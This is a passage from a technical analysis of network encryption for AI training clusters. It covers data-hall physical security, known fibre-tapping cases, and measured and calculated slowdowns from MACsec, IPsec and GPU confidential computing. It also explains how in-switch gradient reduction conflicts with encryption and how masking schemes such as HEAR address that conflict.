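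Ordinary commercial standards are weaker on this last point. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviews widely used standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, and finds that they rarely recommend sufficient controls on such signals outside classified settings. Its main finding is that these standards were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls still apply to it.

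No official standard yet covers the physical security of AI halls. Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft for NIST leaves the site perimeter, the building and the people who work there to a separate effort, so an operator that calls its hall "physically secure" has no agreed standard to measure itself against.

### How a commercial hall compares

CNSS requires assessors to consider certain factors when judging whether someone might exploit a guarded cable. These include unaffiliated tenants in the same building, uncleared people nearby, reliance on contract security firms, and other nearby infrastructure that needs maintenance. Many commercial data centres have all of these.

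In colocation, a company rents space for its servers in a building that another firm owns and runs, often alongside other customers. The landlord controls the doors, hires the guards and maintains the power and cooling. Each customer typically has its own room or cage, but cables between two of its rooms may cross space it does not control. CNSS requires encryption if a cable between two controlled areas passes through uncontrolled floors. An operator that occupies a whole building has no other tenants, but it still needs electricians, cooling engineers and equipment suppliers.

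Many colocation firms also sell a "remote hands" service, in which their technicians swap parts and move cables for customers who are off site. These technicians have permission to touch the equipment, so a locked cage does not protect against them. The customer's protection depends on how the firm vets and supervises them, which the customer may know only from a contract or an audit report.

Construction causes a similar problem. Operators often bring a large site into service in stages, so builders and cable installers may be working near machines that are already training a model. Under the CNSS rules, the responsible official has to recertify guarded cabling after any modification and whenever the threat or the security arrangements change. On a site that grows every few weeks, recertification would be almost continuous.

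Repairs continue after the builders leave. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. This includes all hardware, not just network links, but a faulty link often means that a technician must unplug a cable or replace a transceiver, the module that converts electrical signals to light. CNSS calls for few joints, all of them sealed, whereas a training fabric has plug-in connectors at both ends of every cable so that technicians can change parts quickly. Frequent repairs also make tampering harder to notice, because a person handling cables at an open rack is a normal sight.

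The number of links makes inspection harder still. A cluster with 10,000 single-port accelerators and two layers of switches with equal capacity needs 10,000 links from the machines to the first layer and another 10,000 between the layers. Nobody could inspect the full length of 20,000 bundled cables twice a day, but an operator could realistically guard the room, put alarms on the routes between rooms, and log every visit and repair.

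Modern equipment helps with one part of the inspection. Optical transceivers commonly report how much light they receive, so software can monitor thousands of links for unexplained drops in power. This resembles the comparison with baseline measurements that CNSS recommends, but it can run continuously. It could still miss a tap that diverts very little light, because dirt, temperature and ageing also cause small changes in power.

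The argument for leaving the fabric unencrypted depends on the data hall being able to keep strangers away from it and to watch everyone with a legitimate reason to be there. A good commercial hall can probably keep strangers away, but it is much less clear that it can watch everyone else.

### Recorded intrusions and insiders

There is little public evidence of how well commercial data centres physically protect their training fabrics. They often have SOC 2 audits, but operators usually share the full reports only with customers under confidentiality agreements. Even a clean report would mainly show that the operator's controls met the audit's criteria, not necessarily that they could stop an intelligence service from placing a tap.

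The Register reported that in 2007 robbers cut through a wall at the Chicago data centre of CI Host, a web-hosting company, and stole servers. The robbery shows that intruders can break through a commercial data centre's walls. But these robbers wanted equipment, and the owners knew at once that it was gone, whereas someone tapping a cable would want to go unnoticed.

Insiders have less need to break in. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. They alleged that he uploaded files from Google's network to a personal account, and that he let a colleague scan his badge at a Google office so that he would appear to be there while he was in China. Offices usually have looser controls than data halls, but the badge allegation illustrates that an entry log alone is weak evidence of who was present.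 Encrypting the training fabric would not have prevented the alleged theft, which did not involve a network cable.

There is no widely known case of someone tapping a training fabric inside an AI data hall. The record can't show whether this is because such attacks are rare, since insiders and remote hackers have easier ways to steal data, or because taps are hard to detect or companies keep them secret.

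### Where cables leave the building

Physical protection is a much weaker reason to skip encryption on cables that leave the operator's property. CNSS does allow guarded cabling between nearby buildings. The owner can bury it at least a metre deep, with locks or alarms on the manholes, or, for short runs, suspend it at least five metres above the ground. In either case, the government or the contractor in charge of the cable must own or lease the land it crosses. The rules forbid unencrypted cabling in areas that nobody controls, and CNSS prefers encryption for connections between sites.

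Google learned the risk of trusting such links in 2013. The company leased or owned private fibre between its data centres and had not encrypted all the traffic on it. That October, Barton Gellman and Ashkan Soltani reported in the Washington Post that the US National Security Agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying data from these links and from similar ones at Yahoo. Their evidence came from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. A hand-drawn sketch in one of them showed where Google's servers removed the encryption that protected users' traffic on the public internet, leaving the data readable as it travelled between Google's sites.

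According to the Post, the collection took place outside the United States, and an unnamed telecommunications provider gave the agencies secret access to a cable or switch. The agencies therefore did not need to enter a Google data centre. The guards and locks at the data centres did not protect the fibre between them.

Google had begun encrypting the links before this report appeared. The Post reported in September 2013 that the company approved the project in 2012 and sped it up in June 2013, after the first Snowden disclosures. In March 2014 Google announced that it was encrypting every Gmail message that moved between its data centres.

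Google still relied partly on physical boundaries. In a 2017 white paper on its cloud service, it promised to encrypt data that left the physical spaces it controlled, but not necessarily data that stayed inside them. The 2013 case is strong evidence against treating a private long-distance link as part of a secure building, but it does not show that anyone had tapped cables inside Google's data centers.

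Training fabrics are now starting to include the same kind of link. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft's AI WAN, which joins data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together. They warn that an attacker between two sites can intercept the traffic on such links, or alter it in a man-in-the-middle attack. Dedicated fibre carries no other customers' traffic, but people can still reach the cable somewhere along its hundreds of kilometres.

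Encryption is the obvious remedy on these routes, but it may not be enough against the strongest attackers. Thiergart and colleagues ask for guarded cabling between buildings even when the links are encrypted. They leave open whether anyone can adequately secure a long-distance connection against a capable state, even with several encryption devices in series.

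## Calculated and measured cost in throughput and latency

AWS says that encryption does not slow its back-end network, while Nvidia leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext on some GPUs for speed. Both can be right, because the slowdown depends on which hardware encrypts the data and how long the accelerators wait for data in each training step. Calculations suggest that encryption adds less than one per cent to training time when dedicated hardware does the work. In published experiments, the effect ranged from no visible slowdown to a training job that ran more than forty times slower, mostly because the equipment differed.

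### Longer packets

Encryption makes each packet longer. MACsec adds up to 32 bytes, consisting of the 16-byte tag and a header of up to 16 bytes that identifies the key and packet number the receiver should use. The full 32 bytes is 0.8 per cent of a 4,096-byte payload but 12.5 per cent of a 256-byte one.

Packets already carry other headers, so the loss in payload rate is slightly smaller. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) gives header sizes that add up to 58 bytes for a RoCE packet. On a full link, adding 32 bytes to each packet would cut the payload rate by 0.8 per cent with the large packets and by about 9 per cent with the small ones.

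IPsec can add more overhead. *Securing InfiniBand Networks with the Bluefield-2 Data Processing Unit*, a 2022 conference paper by Diamond, Graham and Clark, puts it at more than 100 bytes per packet in some cases, or 2.4 per cent of a 4,096-byte payload. According to the paper, the extra bytes can also push a packet over the network's size limit, and the network may then split or drop it. To prevent this, the operator has to shrink the payload or raise the limit.

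Most training traffic consists of large transfers, which suit large packets. The 50-megabyte activation transfer in Avesani and colleagues' small example fills 12,288 packets of 4,096 bytes, and MACsec would add about 0.4 megabytes to it. The proportional overhead can be higher for expert traffic. One token's activations in the same example occupy 1,536 bytes, so MACsec would add about 2 per cent to a token sent in its own packet. Frontier models use more values per token, which lowers that percentage.

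### Delay at each step of a collective

A hardware cipher processes each packet as it passes through, so encryption adds little time to one long transfer. The delay matters more when one message must arrive before the next can be sent, as happens many times in collective operations.

In a ring all-reduce of a 1-gigabyte payload over 1,024 accelerators, each with a 400-gigabit port, each accelerator sends just under 2 gigabytes, which takes about 40 milliseconds. It sends the data in 2,046 steps, or 2 × (1,024 − 1), and each step depends on a chunk that arrived in the step before. If encryption adds half a microsecond to every step, the operation takes about 1.0 millisecond, or 2.6 per cent, longer.

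A tree has far fewer steps than a ring. The accelerators combine their values in pairs, then combine the sums in pairs, and so on for ten levels before the total travels back down. The same half-microsecond delay adds only 10 microseconds over these 20 steps. Even without encryption, trees suit small payloads, because the latency of the ring's thousands of steps would far exceed the time spent moving the data. Encryption increases this advantage by adding delay to each step.

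The half-microsecond delay is assumed. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) reports a measured delay for an open-source RDMA engine, designed for network cards built around an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. An AES cipher placed directly in the data path added ten clock cycles, or 25 nanoseconds. If decryption takes as long, each step takes 50 nanoseconds longer, which adds about 0.1 milliseconds in total for the ring and 1 microsecond for the tree.

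That estimate is probably too optimistic for a real deployment. The cipher in *RoCE BALBOA* runs in electronic codebook mode, which encrypts every 16-byte block separately. Identical blocks produce identical ciphertext, so patterns in the data remain visible. The mode also has no authentication tag. AES-GCM does, and a receiver that releases only verified data holds each packet until it has checked the tag. A 4,096-byte packet takes 82 nanoseconds to arrive at 400 gigabits per second, so the delay per step rises to roughly 130 nanoseconds and the ring takes about 0.3 milliseconds longer.

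Link encryption repeats this work on every cable. A packet that crosses three switches travels over four links, so at 130 nanoseconds per link the total delay is a little over half a microsecond. The original assumption is reasonable for MACsec on a route with three switches, but too high for encryption from one network card to another. Neighbours in a ring often have fewer switches between them, which would reduce the MACsec delay. A cipher built for 400 gigabits per second may also have a different delay from the 100-gigabit cipher in *RoCE BALBOA*.

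### From slower communication to slower training

Encryption on the network does not slow the accelerators' own calculations. Let f be the share of a training step that the accelerators spend waiting on communication, and let s be the factor by which encryption lengthens that communication. The calculating part, 1 − f, stays as it was, and the waiting part grows from f to f × s. The encrypted step therefore takes

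1 + f(s − 1)

times as long as the plaintext one.

In the ring example, the extra bytes and the half-microsecond delays together lengthen communication by about 3.3 per cent, so s is 1.033. If the accelerators spend a fifth of each step waiting for communication, training slows by 0.7 per cent.

Published values of f are scarce and vary widely. On Avesani and colleagues' 10-gigabit links, f reached about 24 per cent. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports at most 2.6 per cent for training GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model, over NVLink. At that value, doubling communication time would slow training by only 2.6 per cent.

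The formula can underestimate how much encryption slows training when communication overlaps with computation. Suppose an all-reduce takes 30 milliseconds while the accelerators have 40 milliseconds of other work to do. They never wait, so f is zero and the formula predicts no slowdown. That is correct if encryption lengthens the all-reduce to 40 milliseconds or less, but if it doubles the all-reduce to 60 milliseconds, the accelerators wait for 20.

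Averages can also be misleading, because the job must wait for the slowest exchange. For example, suppose each port changed keys every eleven seconds, as under Hoefler and colleagues' strictest limit, and each change stopped that port's traffic for a millisecond. If 10,000 ports changed keys at the same moment, the job would lose about 0.01 per cent of its time. If they changed keys one after another and every pause held up the whole job, it would be stopped for ten of every eleven seconds.

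Network cards can avoid the pause by loading the next key before the old one expires. *1RMA* (Singhvi, Akella and colleagues, 2020) describes a network card in Google's production data centres that replaces keys with minimal disruption. An operator would still want to measure the slowest exchanges as well as the average.

### Eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of training. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in showing that the technology slows work down little. They used one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and ran each job twice from the same disks, once with confidential computing and once without. Confidential computing encrypted the traffic over NVLink and PCIe and the commands from the processor to the GPUs,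 and it put the job inside a protected virtual machine.

| Training job | Step without confidential computing | Step with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 41 billion parameters, bf16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Dense model, 41 billion parameters, FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The bf16 format uses 16 bits for each number and FP8 uses eight. The dense jobs used tensor parallelism across all eight GPUs, and the mixture-of-experts job spread its experts over them, so all three generated heavy traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid give the training overhead as 10 to 13 per cent, a range that leaves out the FP8 result.

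The paper attributes the entire loss to the encrypted collectives. Matrix multiplication and access to the GPUs' own memory ran as fast as before, which leaves communication as the probable cause. Separate tests on four of the GPUs confirmed that communication had slowed. All-reduce bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a drop of 16 per cent, although the paper prints 10. All-to-all bandwidth fell from 149 to 130 gigabytes per second. Very short writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

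Their tests of inference, in which a finished model answers requests, fit the same explanation. One model used tensor parallelism for its attention layers, which involves all-reduces, and its loss grew from 9 per cent with inputs of 4,000 tokens to 14.5 per cent with inputs of 32,000. Another model avoided those all-reduces, and its loss shrank from 11 to 2 per cent over the same range. The two models also differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

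Lost bandwidth in collectives cannot fully explain the FP8 result, though. A fall from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second makes s about 1.19. To slow a step by 13 per cent, the GPUs would have to spend about 70 per cent of it waiting on communication, which is high but perhaps possible when every layer spans eight GPUs. To slow a step by 24 per cent, as in the FP8 result, they would have to wait for more than the whole step, which is impossible.

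The plaintext FP8 step was slightly longer than the plaintext bf16 one, which contradicts Asad and Grunseid's suggestion that FP8 suffers more because collectives take up a larger share of a shorter step. The delay on short messages and the encryption of commands could each explain part of the gap. In an eight-GPU setup, each command to start a calculation took about 31 microseconds longer, and about 60,000 such delays would account for all the time the bf16 job lost. The training results include neither a count of commands nor a separate time for collectives, so they don't show how much of the loss came from each. It is safest to attribute the 11 to 24 per cent loss in these jobs to the confidential-computing mode as a whole, with NVLink encryption causing an unknown but probably large part of it.

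These results are also weak evidence about a back-end network. The GPUs themselves encrypted the NVLink traffic, which never left the server. Between servers, a network card or switch port would normally do the encrypting, and packets would pass through switches, where they may queue behind other traffic. A ring of eight GPUs also has only 14 steps, compared with 2,046 for a ring of 1,024.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, but they explain why confidential computing would slow it. Their system blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly, whenever confidential computing is on. Data for another server has to go through the host's memory at both ends and cross the encrypted PCIe connection, which carried about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU in their tests. A 400-gigabit port can carry 50 gigabytes per second, so the results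 of a test across servers in this mode might reflect the detour more than the encryption. They expect the TDISP protocol to remove the detour eventually. An operator who encrypts in the network card, without using confidential computing, can keep the direct path today.

### Encryption in software on the GPU

Lee and colleagues measured much larger losses because they had no suitable hardware. They trained six image and language models with data parallelism on two, four and eight GPUs. Nvidia had not released drivers for confidential training across several GPUs, so they wrote their own AES-GCM programs to run on the GPUs. On four GPUs, the average training step took 8.68 times as long as in plaintext, and for GPT-2-XL it took 41.6 times as long.

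Much of this comes from the number of separate encryption and decryption operations. At every step of the ring, each GPU encrypts one chunk and decrypts another. With n GPUs, each one performs 4 × (n − 1) operations per all-reduce, or 12 with four GPUs. The training software also divides the gradients into batches so that it can send some while still computing others. GPT-2-XL needed 142 all-reduces per training step, so each of four GPUs performed 1,704 encryption or decryption operations.

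Each operation had a large fixed overhead, so Lee and colleagues got a large improvement from sending fewer, bigger batches. Raising the batch size from 44 to about 430 megabytes cut the slowdown of GPT-2-XL to 3.03 times on four GPUs and 1.62 times on two. Bigger batches reduced the overlap between communication and computation, a loss that normally outweighs the benefit. In their test of FSDP on two GPUs, the step took 21 per cent longer.

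The formula implies that if communication takes 2.6 per cent of a plaintext step, it would have to take about 79 times as long to slow the step threefold. Longer packets and cipher delays in a network card could not add that much time. The step slowed because the GPUs ran the cipher themselves, including a part of AES-GCM that is hard to run in parallel.

Lee and colleagues checked their programs against Nvidia's real confidential-computing mode, and the training times agreed to within 16 per cent. But they used a single H100, which had no other GPU to exchange gradients with, so the check could not test the traffic that caused the losses. Their experiments are good evidence against encrypting gradients in software on the GPU, but they don't reliably show how hardware encryption would perform.

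### Encryption in a switch without a cipher engine

Bångsbo and colleagues tried encrypting RDMA traffic in the switch instead of on the GPU or the network card. They used a Tofino switch, which lets users reprogram how it handles packets, to encrypt traffic between two servers with 40-gigabit cards. RDMA writes reached 37.2 gigabits per second with a delay of 0.74 microseconds without encryption, but the switch could sustain at most 1.9 gigabits per second with it.

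The switch has no hardware for AES, so Bångsbo and colleagues replaced the cipher's arithmetic with large lookup tables. AES with a 128-bit key encrypts each 16-byte block in ten rounds, and the switch could do only one round each time a packet passed through it. A packet with 128 bytes of data therefore had to pass through 80 times. At that rate, a 4,096-byte payload would need 2,560 passes.

The switch dropped larger packets well before that point. With 256 bytes of data, it lost 18 per cent of packets even at 0.03 gigabits per second, and the program for 384 bytes would not compile. RDMA networks perform badly when packets are lost, and training traffic uses payloads of thousands of bytes, so this design could not serve a training fabric without major changes.

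Bångsbo and colleagues nevertheless argue that their system is viable for production because it works with any network card and loses almost no packets below its ceiling. It might be viable for a slow link with small messages. Its security is also weak, because the switch uses ECB mode without integrity protection and the cable from the sending server to the switch still carries plaintext.

The figure of 1.9 gigabits per second comes from a packet generator sending small payloads, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 37.2 for RDMA writes, and the difference doesn't mean that encryption reduces RDMA throughput by 95 per cent. The comparison mainly illustrates how badly a cipher runs on a chip not designed for it.

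### Encryption in the network card

Network cards can encrypt far faster than software on a server processor. In *RoCE BALBOA*, two FPGA cards exchanged encrypted data through an ordinary data-centre switch and filled a 100-gigabit link. The same cipher running in software on a 16-core server processor reached only about 29 gigabits per second with very large transfers, and much less with small ones. The cipher took up 5 per cent of the FPGA's logic, compared with 3.4 per cent for the whole RDMA engine, but both fitted easily.

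"Line rate" can mean very different speeds, so a claim to reach it should state the speed. *sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020) reports a system that encrypts RDMA in the network card at line rate and adds less than 9 per cent to latency. *RoCE BALBOA* puts that line rate at 25 gigabits per second, one sixteenth of the speed of a 400-gigabit port. According to *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024), general-purpose processors on the card did the encryption, which makes the result difficult to scale up.

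Singhvi and colleagues report that Google's card reached its line rate of 100 gigabits per second and handled up to 100 million operations a second. This is the strongest evidence that fast encryption of remote memory access works outside the laboratory, since Google had the card in production by 2020. The card uses Google's own protocol, which avoids the long-lived connections of standard RDMA, so the result doesn't show that a RoCE or InfiniBand card would perform as well. It also doesn't show that Google used the card for training.

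For RoCE on a commercial card, the best independent test is in *Securing infiniband traffic with bluefield-2 data processing units* (Diamond, Graham and Clark, 2022). The test reached nearly 86 gigabits per second with IPsec on Nvidia's BlueField-2, a network card with its own processor and encryption hardware. The card both encrypted and authenticated the traffic, according to the thesis that reports the same figure, *Securing Infiniband Networks with End-Point Encryption* (Diamond, 2022). Nvidia claims up to 100 gigabits per second for IPsec on this card, but its figure counts all the data on the wire, including headers and tags.

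Encryption may not cause the whole 14-gigabit shortfall, because plaintext RDMA also rarely reaches a port's nominal speed. Bångsbo and colleagues reached 93 per cent of nominal speed with their 40-gigabit cards.

Diamond and colleagues measured much lower throughput in their other paper on the BlueField-2, where ordinary TCP traffic with hardware IPsec reached about 16 gigabits per second over a 100-gigabit fibre. Part of the difference is probably because the host's processor has to handle TCP but not RDMA. They also chose not to run Nvidia's tuning tool. *RoCE BALBOA* cites this slower result, along with its designers' own early tests, to support its claim that BlueField cards cannot encrypt at their full bandwidth. The 86-gigabit result is more relevant to a training fabric, and it shows a much smaller shortfall.

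### The cost in accelerator-hours

On a large cluster, even a small percentage slowdown uses many more accelerator-hours. A training run that would take 90 days on 10,000 accelerators without encryption would need 21.6 million accelerator-hours. Each one per cent that encryption adds to the run time adds 216,000 accelerator-hours and delays the result by almost 22 hours.

The table applies several of the results above to this run. The first three rows come from the formula, on the assumption that the accelerators wait on communication for a fifth of each step. The last three are a large extrapolation because they scale Asad and Grunseid's measurements directly from eight GPUs to 10,000.

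| Case | Increase in training time | Extra accelerator-hours | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 extra bytes on 4,096-byte payloads | 0.16% | 35,000 | 3.5 hours |
| The same, plus 0.5 microseconds per step of the 1,024-member ring | 0.7% | 144,000 | 14 hours |
| Throughput falls from 100 to 86 gigabits per second | 3.3% | 700,000 | 2.9 days |
| Blackwell, mixture of experts | 11% | 2.4 million | 10 days |
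| Blackwell, dense bf16 | 13% | 2.9 million | 12 days |
| Blackwell, dense FP8 | 24% | 5.2 million | 22 days |

The slowdowns in the lower rows are large enough to matter to operators. With the bf16 slowdown, 10,000 encrypted accelerators would do the work of about 8,800 unencrypted ones. The 0.7 per cent slowdown in the second row is equivalent to losing fewer than 70 accelerators, which a laboratory worried about theft of its model might well accept.

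The assumption about waiting time affects the result as much as the choice of encryption. If the accelerators waited for only 2.6 per cent of each step, as in Lee and colleagues' plaintext runs, the 86-gigabit case would lose about 91,000 accelerator-hours instead of 700,000. These figures exclude the further loss on fabrics where encryption means giving up in-network reduction.

### The missing benchmark

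No public benchmark appears to compare the same training job across many servers with and without encryption in the network cards. The card tests sent traffic between pairs of machines, so they show how much a link can carry but not how thousands of accelerators perform when they wait for one another. The training tests used several GPUs but did not measure encrypted RDMA between servers. AWS may have these figures for EFA, but it encrypts that traffic automatically, so its customers presumably have no unencrypted run for comparison.

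A useful test would need at least several hundred accelerators, network cards of 400 gigabits per second or more, and direct transfers between the cards and GPU memory. Only the encryption setting should change between runs. The testers would have to report the average step time, the time spent waiting on communication, the slowest exchanges, and what happens when keys change. They should repeat the test with tensor, data and expert parallelism, because each sends messages of different sizes. If the plaintext cluster normally uses in-network reduction, they should run it both with and without that feature, to separate the slowdown caused by the cipher from the slowdown caused by losing in-network reduction.

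## Protocol analysis of switches that add gradients

Some switches add up the gradients passing through them, and ordinary end-to-end encryption stops them from doing so. Losing this feature can nearly double the data that each accelerator sends in an all-reduce. MACsec also lengthens packets, but this adds less than one per cent when payloads are large. The larger increase affects only clusters that use such switches, and operators can avoid some of it.

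### How the switches add

Adding gradients in switches is called in-network reduction, and the best-known version is Nvidia's SHARP, the Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol. The idea of doing arithmetic in the network dates from the 1980s, when designers wanted switches to combine operations on single memory locations. According to the survey *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026), the idea works better today because switches add long vectors, which spreads the delay of the arithmetic over a lot of data.

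In *Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol (SHARP) Streaming-Aggregation Hardware Design and Evaluation* (2020), Graham, Levi and colleagues describe how SHARP handles long vectors on InfiniBand. Many of them worked for Mellanox, the company that designed SHARP. Nvidia bought Mellanox in 2020. When the network starts up, its management software arranges the switches into trees, with the servers as leaves. Each job then reserves the part of a tree that connects its servers.

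Suppose three workers have the values 7, 12 and 20 at the same position in their gradient vectors. The first two workers connect to one switch and the third to another, and both switches connect to a root switch. The first switch adds 7 and 12 and sends only 19 upward. The second sends 20. The root adds them and sends 39 back down, and each switch copies it to everything below. Real vectors have millions of positions, so the switches process one packet's worth at a time, and later packets travel up while the switches add earlier ones.

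Each worker sends its vector over an InfiniBand connection that ends at the first switch, not at another worker. That switch adds the vectors it receives and sends the sum to its parent switch over a new connection. It therefore needs to read the vectors themselves, whereas an ordinary switch only needs to read addresses.

NVLink switches have a similar feature within a server or rack. A GPU requests the sum of one value from each GPU in its group, and the switch copies the request to all of them (*A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network*, 2026). The switch then adds the values itself and forwards only the result (*TokenWeave*, 2025).

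### How much traffic this saves

In the ring all-reduce described earlier, each of N workers sends a chunk of M/N bytes in each of 2(N − 1) steps, or 2(N − 1)/N × M bytes in total. With a reducing switch, each worker sends its M-byte vector once and receives the sum once. Each worker therefore sends 2(N − 1)/N times as much data in the ring as with the switch, which is 1.75 times as much for eight workers and 1.998 times for 1,024.

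For the 1-gigabyte vector and 400-gigabit ports in the earlier ring example, the all-reduce time falls from about 40 milliseconds to about 20. If accelerators in a cluster with SHARP spend a fifth of each step waiting on all-reduces, losing SHARP would make the step about 20 per cent longer, while the extra bytes of MACsec would add 0.16 per cent. If they wait for only 2.6 per cent of each step, losing SHARP would make it 2.6 per cent longer.

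### Measured gains and adoption

In tests on up to 64 servers, Graham and colleagues found that SHARP's all-reduce reached about 95 per cent of the network's bandwidth and was two to five times as fast as an all-reduce run in software on the servers. The traffic saving explains only a factor of two. The rest probably comes from no longer having the servers' processors do the additions. GPUs add much faster than those processors, so a factor of two is a better estimate of the speedup in training clusters.

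The effect on whole training jobs was smaller. A translation model on four servers ran about 10 per cent faster with one network card per server and 3.7 per cent faster with two. Two other models, on 24 and 32 servers, ran 18 per cent faster. In the translation job, all-reduces took 28 per cent of the run time with a ring and 20 per cent with SHARP. If the rest of the job took as long as before, these shares imply that the total run time fell by a tenth, which agrees with the result for one network card.

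Nvidia reports that doubling all-reduce bandwidth made BERT, a 2018 language model, train 17 per cent faster in a 2021 benchmark. That speedup implies that all-reduces took about 29 per cent of each step without SHARP, if none of the communication overlapped with computation. This is close to the 28 per cent that Graham and colleagues measured. Nvidia also says that an unnamed large service provider gains 10 to 20 per cent on its own AI workloads.

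These gains range from 3.7 to 20 per cent. Giving up SHARP would add 0.8 to 4.3 million accelerator-hours to the 90-day run on 10,000 accelerators considered earlier. The evidence comes from the supplier and mostly from small or old systems, so the range is only a rough guide to a modern cluster.

The number of clusters that use the feature is harder to determine. Nvidia turns on the NVLink version by default wherever the hardware supports it, so most jobs on recent Nvidia servers can presumably use it without anyone deciding to. On InfiniBand, operators have to turn SHARP on. Nvidia's *NCCL-RDMA-SHARP Plugins* describes an add-on for NCCL, the library that most training software uses for communication between Nvidia GPUs, and a setting that enables it.

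InfiniBand SHARP has also been hard to share between jobs. A switch can work on at most two trees at once in the design that Graham and colleagues describe, and a job may have to lock a tree before using it. Nvidia says that this generation supported one AI workload at a time and that the next supports several in parallel. Before the next generation, a cloud company with many customers on one fabric could not have offered SHARP to all of them at once.

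### Why the switch cannot add ciphertext

AES-GCM encrypts a value by exclusive-or with a stream of secret bits, which flips each bit of the value where the secret bit is 1. Suppose one worker encrypts 3 with the secret number 10, which gives 9, and another encrypts 5 with the secret number 6, which gives 3. A switch that adds the ciphertexts gets 12. Decrypting 12 with the first secret gives 6, with the second gives 10, and with both gives 0, but the correct sum is 8.

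The authentication tag causes a second problem. The switch can't make a valid tag for the sum without the key, so workers would discard the sum as a forgery.

Nvidia's products appear to have this conflict. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs blocks multicast, in which an NVLink switch copies one message to several GPUs. Nvidia describes multicast as a feature of NVLink SHARP, and according to *TokenWeave*, the instructions for in-switch addition use multicast addresses, so GPUs in this mode probably cannot use in-switch addition either.

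The measurements do not show how much performance is lost when encryption prevents switches from adding gradients. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, all-to-all exchanges, which involve no addition, lost almost as much bandwidth as all-reduces, so encryption itself probably caused most of both losses. Tinfoil (2026) reports that training throughput falls by 18 to 32 per cent in confidential mode on Blackwell, but this figure combines all the mode's effects and does not isolate the loss of addition in the switches.

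### Trusting the switch

Link encryption avoids the conflict because each switch decrypts the gradients it receives and can add them before encrypting the sum for the next cable. If the switch ports can encrypt at full speed, the operator keeps the reduction in traffic and adds only the cipher's small overhead.

The operator still has to trust every switch in the tree. The switches nearest the servers receive each attached worker's gradients separately, and those higher up receive partial sums. The finished sum passes back down through all of them, so an attacker who controls any one switch can read the combined gradient of the whole group. The attacker could also change the sum, and because workers in SHARP have no independent way to check the addition, they would apply the false result to their weights.

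Giving the switches the workers' encryption keys has the same result but is harder to do. In *HEAR*, Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler (2023) object that routes can change during a job, so every switch in the network would need the keys in case it had to do some of the addition. The objection is weaker for SHARP, because its trees are fixed when the network starts and the operator knows which switches belong to each one. Chrapek et al. also considered running the addition inside a protected environment on each switch, similar to confidential computing on a server, but they expect that moving in and out of it would make it difficult to keep up with the network.

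Protected PCIe, an Nvidia mode for Hopper servers, leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext, but its attestation covers the server's four NVLink switches. Attestation provides a signed report of how each device is configured, so a customer can refuse to start a job if a switch has the wrong configuration. It does not protect against flaws in the approved firmware.

### Adding hidden numbers

Masking lets the switch add values that are hidden from it. Each worker adds a secret random number, the mask, to its value before sending it. The switch adds the masked values, and the workers subtract the total of the masks from the result.

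The arithmetic has to wrap around at a fixed limit, as a clock does at 12. With a limit of 100, only the last two digits of any result count. Take the same values as before, with masks of 55, 81 and 90:

| Worker | Value | Mask | What the switch receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 55 | 62 |
| B | 12 | 81 | 93 |
| C | 20 | 90 | 10 (from 110) |
| Sum, modulo 100 | 39 | 26 (from 226) | 65 (from 165) |

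The switch returns 65. The workers know that the masks add up to 26, so they subtract 26 and get 39. Someone who sees worker A's 62 learns nothing about the 7, because every value from 0 to 99 has exactly one mask that would produce 62, and all masks are equally likely. The limit must be larger than any possible sum, because the workers would also get 39 if the true sum were 139.

In this simple version, each worker needs the total of everyone's masks, so each of 1,024 workers would have to generate 1,024 masks for every position in the vector. HEAR, the system that Chrapek and colleagues built, avoids this by making the masks cancel. Each worker except the last adds its own mask and subtracts the next worker's. In the example, A sends 7 + 55 − 81, which wraps around to 81. B sends 12 + 81 − 90, or 3, and C again sends 10. The switch adds these to get 94. Only A's mask of 55 is left in the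 total, and subtracting it gives 39, as before. Each worker generates two masks to encrypt a value and one to decrypt the sum, however large the group is.

### Keys and missing workers

Workers derive the masks from shared keys rather than sending masks to each other. They use a function such as AES, which turns a key and a counter into numbers that look random. In HEAR, each worker stores its own key, a neighbour's, the first worker's, and three values that the whole group shares. Someone still has to set up these keys securely for each group, and a large training job has many overlapping groups for its different kinds of parallelism.

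The masks must change with every all-reduce. If a worker used the same mask twice, an eavesdropper could subtract one message from the other and see exactly how the gradient had changed. HEAR prevents this by having every worker update a shared number before each operation, so the workers must stay synchronized.

The sum is also meaningless if worker B fails after A has sent its value, because the mask that A subtracted on B's behalf stays in the total. This is a serious problem when the workers are phones that come and go, but less so in a training cluster, where a failed worker usually interrupts the job anyway.

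*NET-SA* (2025) deals with absent workers in federated learning, in which separate organisations or devices train a model together without pooling their data. Each participant sends the seed that generates its masks to the switch, and its masked gradients to a central server. The server sends the switch a list of the participants that are online, and the switch adds up their seeds so that the server can remove the masks. Because the switch adds only the seeds, every masked gradient still travels to the server, and the design does not offer the traffic saving that makes SHARP attractive.

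### Floating-point gradients

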